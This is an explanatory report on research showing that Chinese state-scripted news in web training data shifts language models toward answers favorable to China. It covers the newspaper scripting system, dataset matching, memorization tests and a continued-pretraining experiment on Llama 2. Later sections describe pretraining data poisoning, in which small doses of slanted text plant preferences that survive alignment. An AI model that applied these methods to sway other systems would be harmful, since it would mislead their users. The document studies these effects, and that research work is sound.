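# How Chinese state-media text in training data makes language models more favorable to China

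## The claim, the study and the Chinese media system behind it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the web. Their answers can differ with the language of the question. Someone who asks an American chatbot in Chinese whether Xi Jinping is a good leader, or whether China's courts are fair, tends to get an answer more favorable to China than someone who asks in English.

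Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, trace part of that difference to the Chinese state. They argue that text the state wrote or selected for the Chinese public has spread across the Chinese-language web, that AI companies collected it along with other web text, and that it made the companies' models answer more positively about China's leaders and institutions. Outsiders can check only some of this directly, because companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, keep the details of their training data secret.

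### How text becomes an answer

A model's training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word, part of a word or a single character) in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more likely. This requires no information about who wrote a passage or why, so a phrase that recurs across thousands of documents becomes a likely continuation whether it came from a newsroom or a government office.

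In post-training, the next stage, the developer uses a much smaller set of examples and ratings to teach the model to follow instructions and behave as the developer wants, for instance by declining certain requests. A chatbot's answer about Xi Jinping therefore reflects both stages, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each one contributed.

Waight and colleagues chose China as their case partly because Chinese and English text break into different tokens. They therefore expected questions in Chinese to draw more heavily on Chinese-language training data than questions in English. If that assumption holds, a difference between a model's answers in the two languages can be evidence of what the Chinese data contained.

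Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, and continue its pretraining on documents they choose. Researchers can therefore run an experiment that compares the same model before and after the added training. The GPT and Claude models in the study are commercial systems that run on their companies' computers. Outsiders can send them questions and study the replies, but they cannot remove state text from the training data to see what changes.

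### Comparing two answers

Because how favorable an answer is to China is a matter of judgment, the study's main tests compare answers in pairs rather than scoring each one separately. For the commercial models, the researchers asked each question once in Chinese and once in English. They translated each answer into the other language so that a judge could read both in Chinese or both in English without knowing which one had been translated. The judge picked the answer that reflected more positively on the leader, institution or country in question.

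In one test, nine research assistants judged the answers. All were fluent in Chinese and had either taken substantial coursework on Chinese politics or grown up in China. The team gave them no codebook and told them to use their general political knowledge to decide what "more positive" meant. The larger tests used a language model as the judge instead. The question was always "Which response reflects more positively on", followed by the country's name, and the model judged every pair of answers twice, once in each language. GPT-4o judged the answers of OpenAI's models, and Claude Opus judged those of Anthropic's. An LLM judge can rate thousands of pairs, but it was also trained on web text and may have its own slant, so human ratings remain a useful check.

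The result is a favorability rate:

favorability rate = pairs in which the judge picks the Chinese-prompted answer ÷ all pairs judged

A rate of 50% means no tendency either way. The rate measures how often one answer is more positive than the other, but not how much more positive it is. A model whose Chinese answers were warmer by a single adjective in 80 pairs out of 100 would score 80%, and so would a model whose Chinese answers were glowing in 80 pairs where its English ones were scathing. A score of 80% also doesn't mean that 80% of the answers praise China, since both answers in a pair may be critical, with one less critical than the other.

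In the experiment on an open-weight model, the judge again compares two answers, one from the original model and one from the model after additional pretraining. The rate shows how often the extra documents moved the answer in China's favor.

### How the Chinese state coordinates news

The Communist Party began to commercialize China's press after 1980, and investigative journalism became more common from the late 1980s through the 2000s, sometimes with permission to report on local corruption, according to *Speaking with One Voice*, a research brief from Stanford's SCCEI, which studies China's economy and institutions. Control has tightened since Xi took power in 2012. Much of this control runs through the Publicity Department, the part of the party's Central Committee that handles ideology and oversees the media.

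Chinese authorities send directives to editors, some of which leak. China Digital Times, an independent US-based news site, has published hundreds of them since 2010. The American international broadcaster VOA (2021) quoted several. One on the 2021 floods in Henan province read "Shift the focus of reporting to post-disaster recovery", and one from 2020 on street vendors read "Please do not hype further".

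Such directives shape tone and emphasis. In other cases, central authorities write the article themselves and require newspapers to print it. *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping* (Waight, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) calls this practice scripting and defines it as the coerced reprinting of government-authored articles with light adaptation. Because the orders are secret, the researchers searched for clusters of similar articles that appeared on the same day in 10 or more of 46 newspapers, according to Stanford SCCEI. Ordinary syndicated material, such as weather reports or soccer coverage, rarely forms clusters that large. The researchers then checked the pattern against more than 1,000 leaked directives.

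The method identified 530,694 scripted articles from 2012 to 2022, roughly one in twenty of the corpus. Waight and colleagues put the corpus at about 10 million articles, while the Stanford brief puts it at over 11 million. The method infers scripting from publication patterns, not from known orders, so it has probably mislabeled some ordinary reprints as scripted and could easily have missed scripts that only a handful of papers ran.

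Waight, Yuan and colleagues found at least some scripting in the vast majority of party newspapers on 90% of days in the period. Stanford SCCEI reports that the scripted share of those papers' front pages rose from 6.7% in 2012 to 20.3% in 2021. Scripting is concentrated on the most politically sensitive subjects. Scripts made up 40.6% of articles on diplomacy and 19.9% of those on national politics and ideology, but 4.1% of those on everyday livelihood issues. From the end of December 2019 until shortly before the Wuhan lockdown of 23 January, 708 newspapers together published fewer than 50 articles a day on COVID-19, nearly all of them scripted. Anyone who later collects Chinese newspaper text on such a subject will find little that was not scripted.

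Scripted articles also appear online, where web crawlers can collect them. Between 2012 and 2019, they made up about a tenth of the headline articles on the homepage of Sina.com, a popular news portal. China's internet regulator also keeps a list of approved news sources, 1,456 of them in 2025, and digital platforms may not republish news from any other source, according to China Media Project, which studies the country's press.

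The study's other body of state text is 198,872 news articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users Xi Jinping Thought (the party's official doctrine under its current leader) and shows them approved material from official sources. Alibaba developed the app, reportedly in coordination with the Publicity Department. The app promotes official material openly, whereas scripting is covert because the text appears under a newspaper's own name.

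Waight and colleagues call the two sources together "state-coordinated media". The term leaves out much other media that the state influences. Articles from the same controlled newspapers that the researchers did not trace to a script count as non-scripted state-controlled news, although their editors work under the same directives and censors. The academic literature would broadly call state-coordinated media propaganda, but Waight and colleagues avoid that word because people sometimes use it as a political attack on media they oppose. The 2025 newspaper study, whose four authors all worked on the later *Nature* paper, used the term "scripted propaganda" throughout.

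### Influence without control or intent

Public concern about politics in chatbots has mostly focused on their owners and regulators, who can decide how the models behave. As Osmonbekov (2026) wrote in *Fortune*, regulators and researchers had spent the previous year warning that Chinese models such as DeepSeek come with Beijing's censorship built in. China has legal authority over DeepSeek's developer and can require changes. American developers also intervene in their own products. In 2025 xAI acknowledged that a change to the software behind its chatbot Grok had steered it toward a particular political topic.

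The Chinese government does not regulate OpenAI or Anthropic, but it could have the influence that Waight and colleagues describe without contacting either company. It shapes what people in China publish, partly by supplying text and partly by removing criticism, and the companies collect what remains.

This resembles data poisoning, in which someone plants text on the web or in a dataset to change how a model behaves, but the intent is different. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, quotes an editor at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, who describes state-backed outlets that often publish mainly to infect AI models with false claims. The collection of Chinese newspaper scripts ends in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the officials who wrote them were almost certainly thinking of newspaper readers. *State media control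 impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a plain-language account of the research in Good Authority, reports no evidence of past attempts by governments to influence models deliberately, but predicts such attempts in future, if they are not already under way.

The effect on a reader could be much the same whether or not anyone intended it. A person who opens *People's Daily* knows whose newspaper it is, but a chatbot can repeat the same position in its own neutral voice without citing a source. The researchers compare this to laundering.

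In 2021, two members of the team, Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts, compared simple language models built from Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese online encyclopedia, with ones built from Chinese-language Wikipedia. They found that words such as "democracy" had different associations in the two. They broadened the argument in a 2023 essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, "The Authoritarian Data Problem". The newer study extends this work to chatbots that people use every day.

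### The paper and its six studies

*Nature* received the manuscript on 25 October 2024, and a version circulated in 2025 under a blunter title, "Propaganda is already influencing large language models". The journal accepted the paper on 8 April 2026, published it online on 13 May and in print on 16 July. Waight and colleagues acknowledge in Good Authority that the companies had essentially retired the models in the paper's figures by then, so the team reran its tests on newer ones and put the results on a companion website.

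The paper contains six studies, five of them on China:

1. The team searched CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from the Common Crawl archive of the web, for long passages that also occur in state-coordinated media.
2. To find out whether commercial models had probably seen such text in training, the researchers gave them the first half of characteristic phrases and checked how closely they reproduced the rest.
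3. They continued the pretraining of an open-weight Llama model on scripted news, on non-scripted state-controlled news and on general Chinese web text, and compared the effects on its answers.
4. They put political questions of their own to commercial models in Chinese and in English.
5. They repeated that comparison with questions that real people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.
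6. For 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its language, they tested whether the language gap varies with press freedom.

Waight and colleagues do not regard any one of these six results as decisive. Each has other possible explanations, some of them harmless, but they argue that state control of the media fits all six better than any rival explanation does. The rival that takes them the most work to address is that people who write in Chinese may view China more favorably than people who write in English, with or without a directive from the Publicity Department.

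## How state-written text enters training data

Because commercial training data is secret, Waight and colleagues began with CulturaX, which anyone can search. It holds 6.3 trillion tokens of cleaned web text and includes 189 million documents in Chinese. Its text comes from Common Crawl, an archive of more than 250 billion web pages that AI developers commonly use.

### Matching web pages to official articles

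A web page rarely contains an official article and nothing else, because the crawler also saves the advertisements and other stories around it. The researchers therefore looked for substantial overlap, not exact copies. They broke each document into sequences of five consecutive words and scored pairs of documents by cosine similarity, a standard measure of text reuse. If no sequence occurs twice within a document, the formula is

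similarity = shared sequences ÷ √(sequences in document A × sequences in document B)

Suppose an official article has 100 distinct sequences, a web page has 400, and they share 40. The score is 40 ÷ √(100 × 400) = 0.2, which is exactly the team's cutoff for a match. The page reproduces 40% of the article, but that makes up only 10% of the page. Additional text on the page lowers the score, so a page that reprinted the whole article would still miss the cutoff if it had more than 2,500 distinct sequences.

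Two research assistants read sampled pairs to check whether the cutoff made sense. They looked for signs that one text was copied from the other or that both drew on a third. Among pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant found such signs in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%, and the percentages rose with the score. Some of the weakest matches are therefore probably accidental, but most are not. The assistants read only pairs that involved scripted newspaper articles, and the team assumed that the results would also hold for articles from the Xuexi Qiangguo app.

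About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents, or 1.64%, matched state-coordinated media, sharing long stretches of wording with it. The rate is much higher on the subjects that the state scripts most. For nine search terms covering China's leaders, political institutions and economy, between 3.28% and 23.98% of the pages that mention the term matched. Pages about soccer or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

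The researchers repeated the search with a broader set of state media: 7.2 million articles from Xinhua, the largest state news agency, and almost ten years of transcripts from the main evening news on state television. The pattern was the same, but match rates were higher throughout. They were higher even for soccer and the weather because Xinhua also covers ordinary news.

### The Wikipedia comparison

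Waight and colleagues write, in the paper and on their companion website, that the 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. The comparison is uneven because the team found state text by its wording, wherever it appeared, but counted a page as Wikipedia only if it had a Wikipedia web address. The resulting Wikipedia share, 0.0402% of documents, leaves out copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. CulturaX's makers also removed duplicates, and in some cases they may have kept the copy and deleted the original.

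In a fairer test in the paper's supplement, the team matched 745,640 Chinese Wikipedia articles by text, with the same cutoff it used for its roughly 620,000 state-coordinated articles. The Wikipedia articles matched 0.13% of CulturaX's Chinese documents, which lowers the ratio of state-coordinated to Wikipedia matches to about 12. By web address alone, Chinese government and court websites supply 1.65% of the documents, again about 41 times Wikipedia's share, but this counts everything those sites publish, most of which is not news.

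### Official wording on unofficial sites

Only 12.2% of the matched pages come from known government or news websites, compared with 7.64% of all Chinese documents in CulturaX. The team's list of 3,383 Chinese news websites was surely incomplete, so the true share is probably somewhat higher. The ten sites with the most matches include Xinhua, the State Council and a site owned by the party's Beijing committee, but also a biotech company, a machinery manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Together the ten account for about 21,000 matches, less than 1% of the total.

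Few of these pages are reprints. When research assistants judged the subject of each matched pair, they most often found that one or both texts had no central subject, usually because the web page combined several unrelated items. Waight and colleagues infer that crawlers collect some scripted articles directly from outlets that had to print them, but that official text more often enters the dataset through standard phrases that spread from one document to another without anyone ordering it. For example, a company that posts a notice about a party congress has good reason to use the party's wording.

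The 1.64% therefore measures how far official language has spread more than how many official articles a model is trained on. It also doesn't distinguish approval from criticism, because a foreign newspaper article that quoted a long official statement to criticize it could match too.

In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) searched Common Crawl for 326 websites known to follow China's information controls, including government sites and state media, and found content from 325. They counted a site if even one of its pages appeared, so the result does not show how much text the archive holds from these sites. They add that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Common Crawl, which makes it likely that later models were trained on it too.

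In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured volume by searching FineWeb, another open collection derived from Common Crawl, for the addresses of state media around the world. They extracted 118 million articles, but state outlets supply only 0.2% of FineWeb's Chinese-language pages. A count by address misses copies on other sites, which can explain why this share is lower than the 1.64% of Chinese documents that Waight and colleagues matched. If 12.2% of those matches come from known government and news sites, those pages also make up about 0.2% of the Chinese documents. The two site lists differ, so the close agreement is partly luck.

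The same dataset contains 2.35 million English-language pages from Chinese state outlets, counting repeat captures of the same page. These pages are a very small share of the English text, but a few outlets can make up a much larger share in languages with little text online. State media of all kinds make up 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, for example.

### Why state text is plentiful

Developers need enormous amounts of text and prefer free text. State outlets don't depend on subscriptions, so they can leave their articles open to everyone, including crawlers. Many independent newspapers can't do this. Some charge readers, and the *New York Times* has sued to stop AI companies from using its work without payment. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that most major legacy news sites block AI companies' crawlers because those companies don't pay for access. FDD studied the sources that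 chatbots cite when they search the web, but a blocked crawler can't gather training data either.

Li and colleagues found that, among state-media pages in the English crawls, the share from outlets whose governments control the editorial line rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The rest came from editorially independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. The last jump, which began in late 2024, happened because publishers opted out of crawling. Pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, while pages from controlled ones changed far less. These figures use 2025 labels for every year; with 2022 labels, the share rose from 33% to 82%. State media of both kinds made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025. The non-English data end in mid-2024, too early to show whether the same jump occurred in Chinese.

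The Chinese state also suppresses text that competes with its own. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, a 2024 paper on how well models represent the values of different societies, describes how the state blocks foreign platforms such as Wikipedia, deletes sensitive posts, and intimidates people into censoring themselves. The paper concludes that this leaves models to learn from poorer sources, including state media and spam. Searching a dataset can't count the articles that censors deleted or that people were afraid to write, so Study 1 measures the text the state added to the Chinese web but not the effect of this censorship.

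### Training data made for the purpose

State-written text can enter training data without the state having AI in mind, but China now also produces training data deliberately. *El régimen chino quiere moldear a su medida los modelos* (Wang, 2026), a *New York Times* report published in Spanish in *La Nación*, describes a plan to produce high-quality training data and export it. One reason is that Chinese text is scarce, making up just 1.3% of the world's web content according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026). Beijing has a plan running to 2028 to build national datasets.

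Politics is another reason. In *爭奪AI時代話語權 中國推具「中國特色」數據集*, Harry (2026) reports for the newspaper *Sing Tao* that China wants datasets with "Chinese characteristics" to end the dominance of English and Western thinking in training data. The policy also has economic aims. In *The world faces an AI data crunch*, Jiang (2026) links the effort to a strategy for building AI into Chinese industry, and data used to train a robot to sort parts is unlikely to contain much ideology.

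The Chinese Internet Basic Corpus, a curated collection of Chinese text, reached version 4.0 in September 2026. Cowhig (2026), in *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure*, introduces a translation of the announcement and suggests that the curators may filter out ideologically suspect material. This is the translator's inference, but it is plausible because a curated Chinese corpus is unlikely to contain many banned opinions.

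A foreign developer has to choose to use such a dataset, whereas scripted news is collected with the rest of a web crawl. That choice may be easy for a company short of clean Chinese text. The Xuexi Qiangguo articles in the study came from one such dataset, an open Chinese corpus on Hugging Face, a site where developers share data and models. Anyone assembling a training set can download all the articles in one file.

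### What commercial models have memorized

Waight and colleagues used memorization to look for evidence that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were trained on official text, since finding that text in open datasets does not prove it. A model that can finish an unusual passage nearly word for word was probably trained on it. The test misses most of a model's training data, because models memorize only a small part of it. Carlini and colleagues had earlier estimated that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, memorized about 1% of its training data. Larger models memorize more, and all models memorize repeated text best.

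The researchers picked passages that models were likely to have memorized if they had seen them. They used a statistical method called lasso regression to select the 1,000 20-word phrases that best distinguish state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text, and the 1,000 that best mark the other web text. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real one using normalized edit distance. This is the number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. A score of 0 means an exact copy, and the researchers counted anything below 0.4 as memorized.

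One of the official phrases begins by invoking Xi Jinping Thought as a guide. Its second half is a string of party slogans, translated as "Four Consciousnesses", "Four Confidences" and the start of "Two Upholds". A model reproduced all 14 Chinese characters of this second half. It would still have passed with five characters wrong, a score of 5 ÷ 14 = 0.36, but would have failed with six, a score of 0.43.

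The five commercial models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the official phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary web phrases. These percentages exclude phrases that a model refused to complete, an average of 63 official phrases and 40 ordinary ones.

The 0.4 cutoff is loose. One completion that passed, with a score of 0.35, correctly finished the name of Xi's doctrine but then continued with different words, which any model trained on Chinese news could do. With a stricter cutoff of 0.2, the rates fall by about half. The pattern was similar for 30-word phrases, though the rates were lower and GPT-3.5 completed slightly fewer official phrases than ordinary ones.

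In a further test with longer passages, the researchers took 6,499 articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day, chose three consecutive sentences at random from each, and gave the models the first half. The models produced 50 successful completions of 37 different passages. Claude 3 Opus produced 26 of them, GPT-3.5 Instruct 10, GPT-4o nine, GPT-4 four and Claude 3 Sonnet one. Even Opus's total is only about 0.4% of the articles, but the researchers only wanted to find out whether the models could complete any of the passages.

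Four of GPT-4o's nine cases are weaker evidence. They come from reports of Xi's condolence telegrams after a plane fire in Moscow and the explosion in Beirut. The telegrams share most of their wording, so a model trained on one could produce much of the other. Opus reproduced without error a passage on training legal officials to be loyal to the party, the state, the people and the law. This is stronger evidence, but Opus could have learned the passage from any of the many sites that copied it.

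### Are official phrases just easy to guess?

Official Chinese is formulaic, so a model might complete its phrases by guessing. To test this, the team calculated the Shannon entropy of each opening, a measure of how uncertain its continuation is:

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Here p(x) is the share of cases in which the words x follow the opening. An opening that always continues the same way has an entropy of 0, and entropy rises as the continuations become more numerous and more evenly spread. The researchers estimated these shares from about 9.5 million CulturaX documents.

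The official phrases were harder to predict than the ordinary web phrases, with a median entropy of 0.836 against 0.00241. Only 6.47% of the official openings had a single observed continuation, compared with 44% of the others. There were far fewer examples of the official openings (a median of 89, against 3,469), but the pattern held after adjusting for that.

This answers the objection but raises a doubt about the comparison. Many of the ordinary phrases are website boilerplate, such as notices that a site has reprinted an article without endorsing its views. They are more common in CulturaX and easier to predict, so models should complete them more often than the official phrases. They don't, possibly because developers remove boilerplate before training. If so, the ordinary phrases are a weak baseline, and the rate at which models complete official phrases is more informative than the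 gap between the two rates.

### The 2026 rerun

The team repeated the phrase test on ten newer models and published the results on a page of its companion website, *Memorization Evidence*. The models again completed official phrases more often than ordinary ones, and newer and larger models had higher rates. However, the team had changed the procedure in several ways.

| | Test in the paper | 2026 rerun |
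|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and 4.3, DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max |
| Instruction | Continue the sentence, or no instruction | Continue directly, without comment, explanation or translation |
| Maximum answer length | 64 tokens | 256 tokens |
| Part of the answer compared | The beginning | The best-matching stretch anywhere |

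The researchers added the instruction because Gemini and some other models otherwise replied in English with remarks about the text. They also changed the comparison because newer models tend to put an introduction before the continuation, so checking only the beginning of the answer would miss phrases the models had memorized.

Still, the changes make it hard to tell how much of the increase comes from the models. The team rescored the old models' answers with the new matching method, which can only raise a rate, but did not run those models again. The old answers are therefore still at most 64 tokens long and were generated without the new instruction. A 256-token answer has about four times as many places where a near match can occur, sometimes by accident. Part of the rise is probably real, though, because larger models should memorize more.

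Comparing official and ordinary phrases within a single model is safer, because both kinds of phrase received the same treatment. Chinese companies built DeepSeek and Qwen, so the results for those models don't show whether Chinese state text has reached foreign models.

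## What further training on state text does to a model's answers

A model could memorize party slogans without becoming more favorable to the party. Training the same large model from scratch many times, with different amounts of state text, would be the best way to measure the text's effect, but it costs far too much. Waight and colleagues instead continued the pretraining of a finished open-weight model, Meta's Llama 2 13B, on Chinese documents. This is the only one of the six studies in which the researchers changed the training data themselves and measured the result.

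Meta had trained Llama 2 on very little Chinese text, so the original model had learned almost nothing from Chinese state media. With 13 billion parameters, it fit on a single data-center GPU and could still write coherent answers.

### Three sets of documents

The researchers trained three copies of the model, each on a different set of Chinese documents:

- **Scripted news:** 41,517 newspaper articles traced to government scripts.
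- **Non-scripted state-controlled news:** 41,517 articles from the same group of 46 newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length.
- **General web text:** CulturaX documents of similar length. The team removed any with a similarity above 0.1 to state-coordinated media, half the cutoff it used to define a match in Study 1.

The team matched the news articles using a topic model, a statistical method that estimates how much of an article belongs to each of 110 topics. The team then merged the topics into broad categories such as local politics or business and finance. It dropped 6,034 scripted articles, 12.7% of the sample, because it found no match for them. Most came from combinations of topic, year and length in which scripted articles outnumbered the others, so the experiment probably leaves out some of the most tightly controlled news.

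### The training

The team used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap way to train a large model. LoRA leaves the original parameters alone and learns a small correction to add to them. Most parameters sit in large grids of numbers called weight matrices. For each matrix W, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B and A, and the model then uses (apart from a scaling factor)

W′ = W + BA

If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. At rank 32, the setting in the main experiment, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows. Training adjusts only the 320,000 numbers in B and A, 1.3% as many as W contains.

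Training ran for 1,000 steps of 64 examples each, with up to 512 tokens per example. The team saved a version of the model every 6,400 examples. The 64,000 examples contain at most 33 million tokens, about 1/190,000 of the number in CulturaX.

Each news set has 41,517 articles, and Waight and colleagues don't explain how these became 64,000 examples. Either the software cut long articles into pieces, or it went through the set about one and a half times. Cutting seems likely, because 512 tokens cover only a few paragraphs of Chinese. In that case the first 6,400 examples came from fewer than 6,400 articles, although the team's companion web page *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* counts each example as a document.

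The team trained every saved version on the same 6,706 instruction examples, almost entirely in English, so that the models could answer questions. The original Llama 2 received the same training, so the models differed only in the added Chinese text.

### How the answers changed

The test used 144 questions in Chinese about China, such as whether its courts are trustworthy, whether it is a democracy or a dictatorship, and whether leaders from Mao Zedong to Xi Jinping did more good than harm. GPT-4o judged each answer against the original model's.

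After further training on only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favorable answer almost 80% of the time, or on about 115 of the 144 questions. Guessing would give 72. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 144) = 0.033, so the 95% margin is about 6.5 percentage points either way. Chance therefore can't explain the result, but the margin is somewhat too narrow because the questions overlap. Eighty-four of them combine the same seven wordings with 12 institutions, such as the legal system and the central bank.

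The other two sets of documents also made the model more favorable to China, though by less, so a comparison with the original model alone would prove little about the effect of state text. Llama 2 was trained on so little Chinese that almost any Chinese text might have shifted its answers, perhaps because people who write in Chinese are friendlier to China or because the model got better at the language. The general web text shows how large a shift to expect from ordinary Chinese.

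The non-scripted news allows a stricter comparison because it comes from the same newspapers and years as the scripted news and covers the same broad subjects. If scripted news shifts the model's answers further, the most likely reason is that the government wrote it. But this comparison can't show the full effect of state control, since directives and censorship shaped both sets of articles.

Training on scripted news made the model more positive mainly about China. Its answers about the other five countries in the test, including the United States and Russia, changed much less.

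The researchers published some of the answers in English translation. The table summarizes those to two questions, with the further-trained models at 64,000 examples.

| Model | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 2 | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government | To a certain extent; they follow laws and procedures |
| Trained on general web text | Yes, and the Communist Party leads the government | Yes; the system is multi-party and voting is free |
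| Trained on non-scripted news | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid system | Yes, but the government may influence results and many rules are unfair |
| Trained on scripted news | No, its socialist system is a form of democracy | Yes; the government supervises voting strictly and punishes misconduct |

The four answers to the autocracy question fall in the order expected from Waight and colleagues' argument. Training on ordinary controlled news was enough to change the model's answer from yes to no, and training on scripted news led it to claim that China is a democracy.

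The answers about elections show a less clear pattern. The model trained on general web text wrongly describes the elections as multi-party and is about as positive as the model trained on scripts. The model trained on non-scripted news gives the most critical answer of the four, although one of the rules it calls unfair is that candidates must be Chinese citizens. GPT-4o judged only which answer was more positive, so a false statement could raise a model's score as easily as a true one.

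### Effects in other languages

The team also asked the scripted-news model the China questions in seven other languages. The effect was largest in Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and in Japanese. It was smaller in Korean and English.

Waight and colleagues attribute this to shared tokens. Training on simplified Chinese changes how the model processes the tokens in that text, which partly carries over to other languages that use many of the same tokens. Japanese, for example, writes the name of China with the same two characters as simplified Chinese, 中国. Traditional Chinese shares the most tokens with simplified Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean, which fits the results. However, the experiment didn't vary token overlap on its own. Traditional Chinese is also the same language in another script, so shared grammar and vocabulary may explain some of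 the effect.

The weaker effect in English matters for the tests of commercial models because they compare Chinese answers with English ones. If state text also makes the English answers somewhat more favorable to China, the difference between them understates the total influence of state text.

### How closely this resembles real training

In the experiment, the model was trained on the state text after all its other pretraining data. Later examples tend to have more influence because each update can overwrite what the model learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A commercial developer mixes Chinese news with other text, much of which comes later in training. The 80% figure therefore doesn't measure how much state text changes ChatGPT's answers. Waight and colleagues present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism and say they don't know how closely it resembles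 commercial training.

The topic matching is another weakness, because the argument depends on comparing scripted and non-scripted news. A script praising a provincial party meeting and a report on a county's road budget could both count as local politics, so some of the difference between the two models may come from what the articles were about rather than who wrote them.

When the team translated the instruction examples into Chinese and repeated the experiment, the effect shrank for all three sets of documents. Commercial developers do far more post-training than this, presumably some of it in Chinese, so their models may keep less of the effect.

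Three other checks supported the study's results. The results barely changed at rank 8, where training adjusts a quarter as many numbers. Repeating the experiment on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, led to the same conclusions, including the spread to other languages. The team also had GPT-4o rate each answer on its own, as positive about China or not, instead of comparing it with the original model's answer. The share of positive answers rose, most of all after training on scripted news. These checks make it unlikely that the result depends on one model or one way of scoring. They don't address recency or topic matching, which were the same in every version. Both models are also small by commercial standards.

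### Closer matching and smaller doses

A more recent experiment on American politics used much more closely matched training texts. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same models on 52,304 political articles that appear in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia, a rival encyclopedia that leans further right. They had simulated left-wing and right-wing users argue with the models and counted how often each model endorsed the user's argument.

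After training on Wikipedia, the 8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 endorsed left-wing users 13.1 percentage points more often than right-wing users. After training on Grokipedia, it endorsed left-wing users 1.2 points less often than right-wing users. The 32-billion-parameter version endorsed left-wing users more often by 8.6 points after training on Wikipedia and by 0.1 points after training on Grokipedia. Both encyclopedias covered the same subjects, so the choice of subject can't explain the shift. This supports the idea that slant in the text is enough to change a model's answers, although agreeing with a user is different from praising a government.

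The experiments on slanted text also differ in the share and amount of it they used. In the scripted-news model, all of the added text was scripted. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), researchers continued pretraining models on text containing false facts and varied how much of the text was false. When 10% was false, the models preferred the false answer in 5–9% of cases, and when 50% was false, they did so in 27–33%. The changes tended to be sudden. When all the text was false, a shift was visible after about 100,000 tokens. Waight and colleagues' first saved version had trained on up to 3.3 million tokens of scripted news, so its early jump to almost 80% is less surprising than it looks.

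Much smaller amounts of slanted text can also influence a model. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on web text mixed with a little text that favored one company over another, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how often the finished model rated a statement favoring the promoted company as more likely than the same statement with the names swapped. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, this rate rose by 11 percentage points when the slanted text made up 0.001% of the training tokens, and by 19 points at both 0.01% and 0.1%.

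This partly answers the objection about recency, since the slanted text was part of pretraining from scratch rather than a separate stage at the end. The doses are also well below the 1.64% match rate in CulturaX, although many of the matching pages may contain only a few official phrases. But Graf and colleagues' passages were far more direct than news, since each one recommended a company outright, in much the same form as the test.

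### Does the effect survive post-training?

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reported that preferences planted in pretraining still showed after alignment, the part of post-training that teaches a model to be helpful and avoid harm. Graf and colleagues found that, at the 0.1% dose, instruction training left about 40% of the effect in their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, but under 15% in their two largest. When the slanted passages had no question-and-answer labels, which makes them more like ordinary prose, the effect in the two largest models almost disappeared.

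The scripted-news effect did persist after instruction training, but that training was almost all in English and the questions were in Chinese. Graf and colleagues used English to plant the slant, train the model to follow instructions and test it. These results, along with the weaker effect after Chinese instruction training, suggest that post-training removes a slant best in the languages it covers. No experiment here tests that directly, and the companies don't publish how much of their post-training is in Chinese.

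Post-training can also add its own slant. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) placed three model families on a scale built from US survey answers. The versions with only pretraining were near the political center, while the instruction-trained versions were close to strong Democrats.

A model may also keep a slant that its answers don't reveal. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) describes an experiment that pushed a model's internal activity in a partisan direction before and after alignment. This made the model's political answers partisan before alignment, but they stayed balanced afterward. The internal shift was the same size in both cases, but the method of calculation guaranteed that, so it isn't evidence that the partisan structure survived alignment.

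The most direct challenge comes from *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026). Bladon and Bent asked the base version (pretraining only) and chat version (with post-training) of seven open-weight models which of two countries had acted more justifiably in an invented dispute. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral on China, including Qwen 2.5, which Alibaba pretrained mostly on Chinese text, according to Bladon and Bent. The Qwen base model scored −0.15 on a log-odds scale where 0 is neutral, while the chat version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favor. Post-training moved all three Western models against China.

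Qwen's base model showed no sign of favoring China, though it should have if Chinese text in pretraining has that effect. One possible reason is that the test covered border clashes, cyberattacks and other disputes between countries, not China's leaders and institutions. Bladon and Bent also concede that base models may have leanings that a choice between A and B doesn't reveal.

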